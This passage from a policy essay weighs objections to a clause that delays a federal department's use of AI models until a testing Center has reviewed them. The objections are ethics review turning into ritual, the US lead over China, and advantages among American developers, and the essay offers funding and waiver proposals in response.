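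Critics also worry that a review will become a ritual. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that institutions use ethics paperwork as a substitute for changing decisions, and that reviewers need the power to refuse. In their model, six people or organisations share responsibility for a decision, and each has a 95 per cent chance of coordinating with the next:

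> Enforceable share of responsibility without a veto: 0.95^5 ÷ 6 ≈ 13 per cent
>
> With a veto: 100 per cent

The model illustrates their argument but doesn't test it, because they chose the 95 per cent figure and assumed that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable. The history of Bigeye and the cargo portals is better evidence. The bomb's critics at GAO could not stop its certification, but Customs helped to stop the portals, which it would have had to use. The power to refuse seems to help most when the people who hold it would have to use the product themselves. That is a reason to have the employees in the trial, or their managers, report faults directly to the Center.

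Opponents of any delay also point to China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the American lead at six to twelve months, and a nine-month study could use up that entire lead. But the clause delays only one department's use of a model, while the developer keeps training and selling to everyone else. The delay could put the country behind in AI development only if federal purchases paid for much of that work, and at present they don't. The objection is stronger for military and cyber defence, where an enemy might use a new model before an American agency had finished testing it. Those agencies would need a larger waiver than the $5 million here, or a limited deployment that begins at once and expires unless the reviewer approves it.

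Competition between American companies is a more practical worry. The first developer to pass could become the department's regular supplier while others waited for the Center to test them. Congress can reduce that advantage by letting the Center test several models at once and by paying for the tests, so that a smaller company doesn't need $10 million before it can bid. If the Center could find enough staff, the department could use $30 million to have three models reviewed by the end of February and let the best two compete in the trial.
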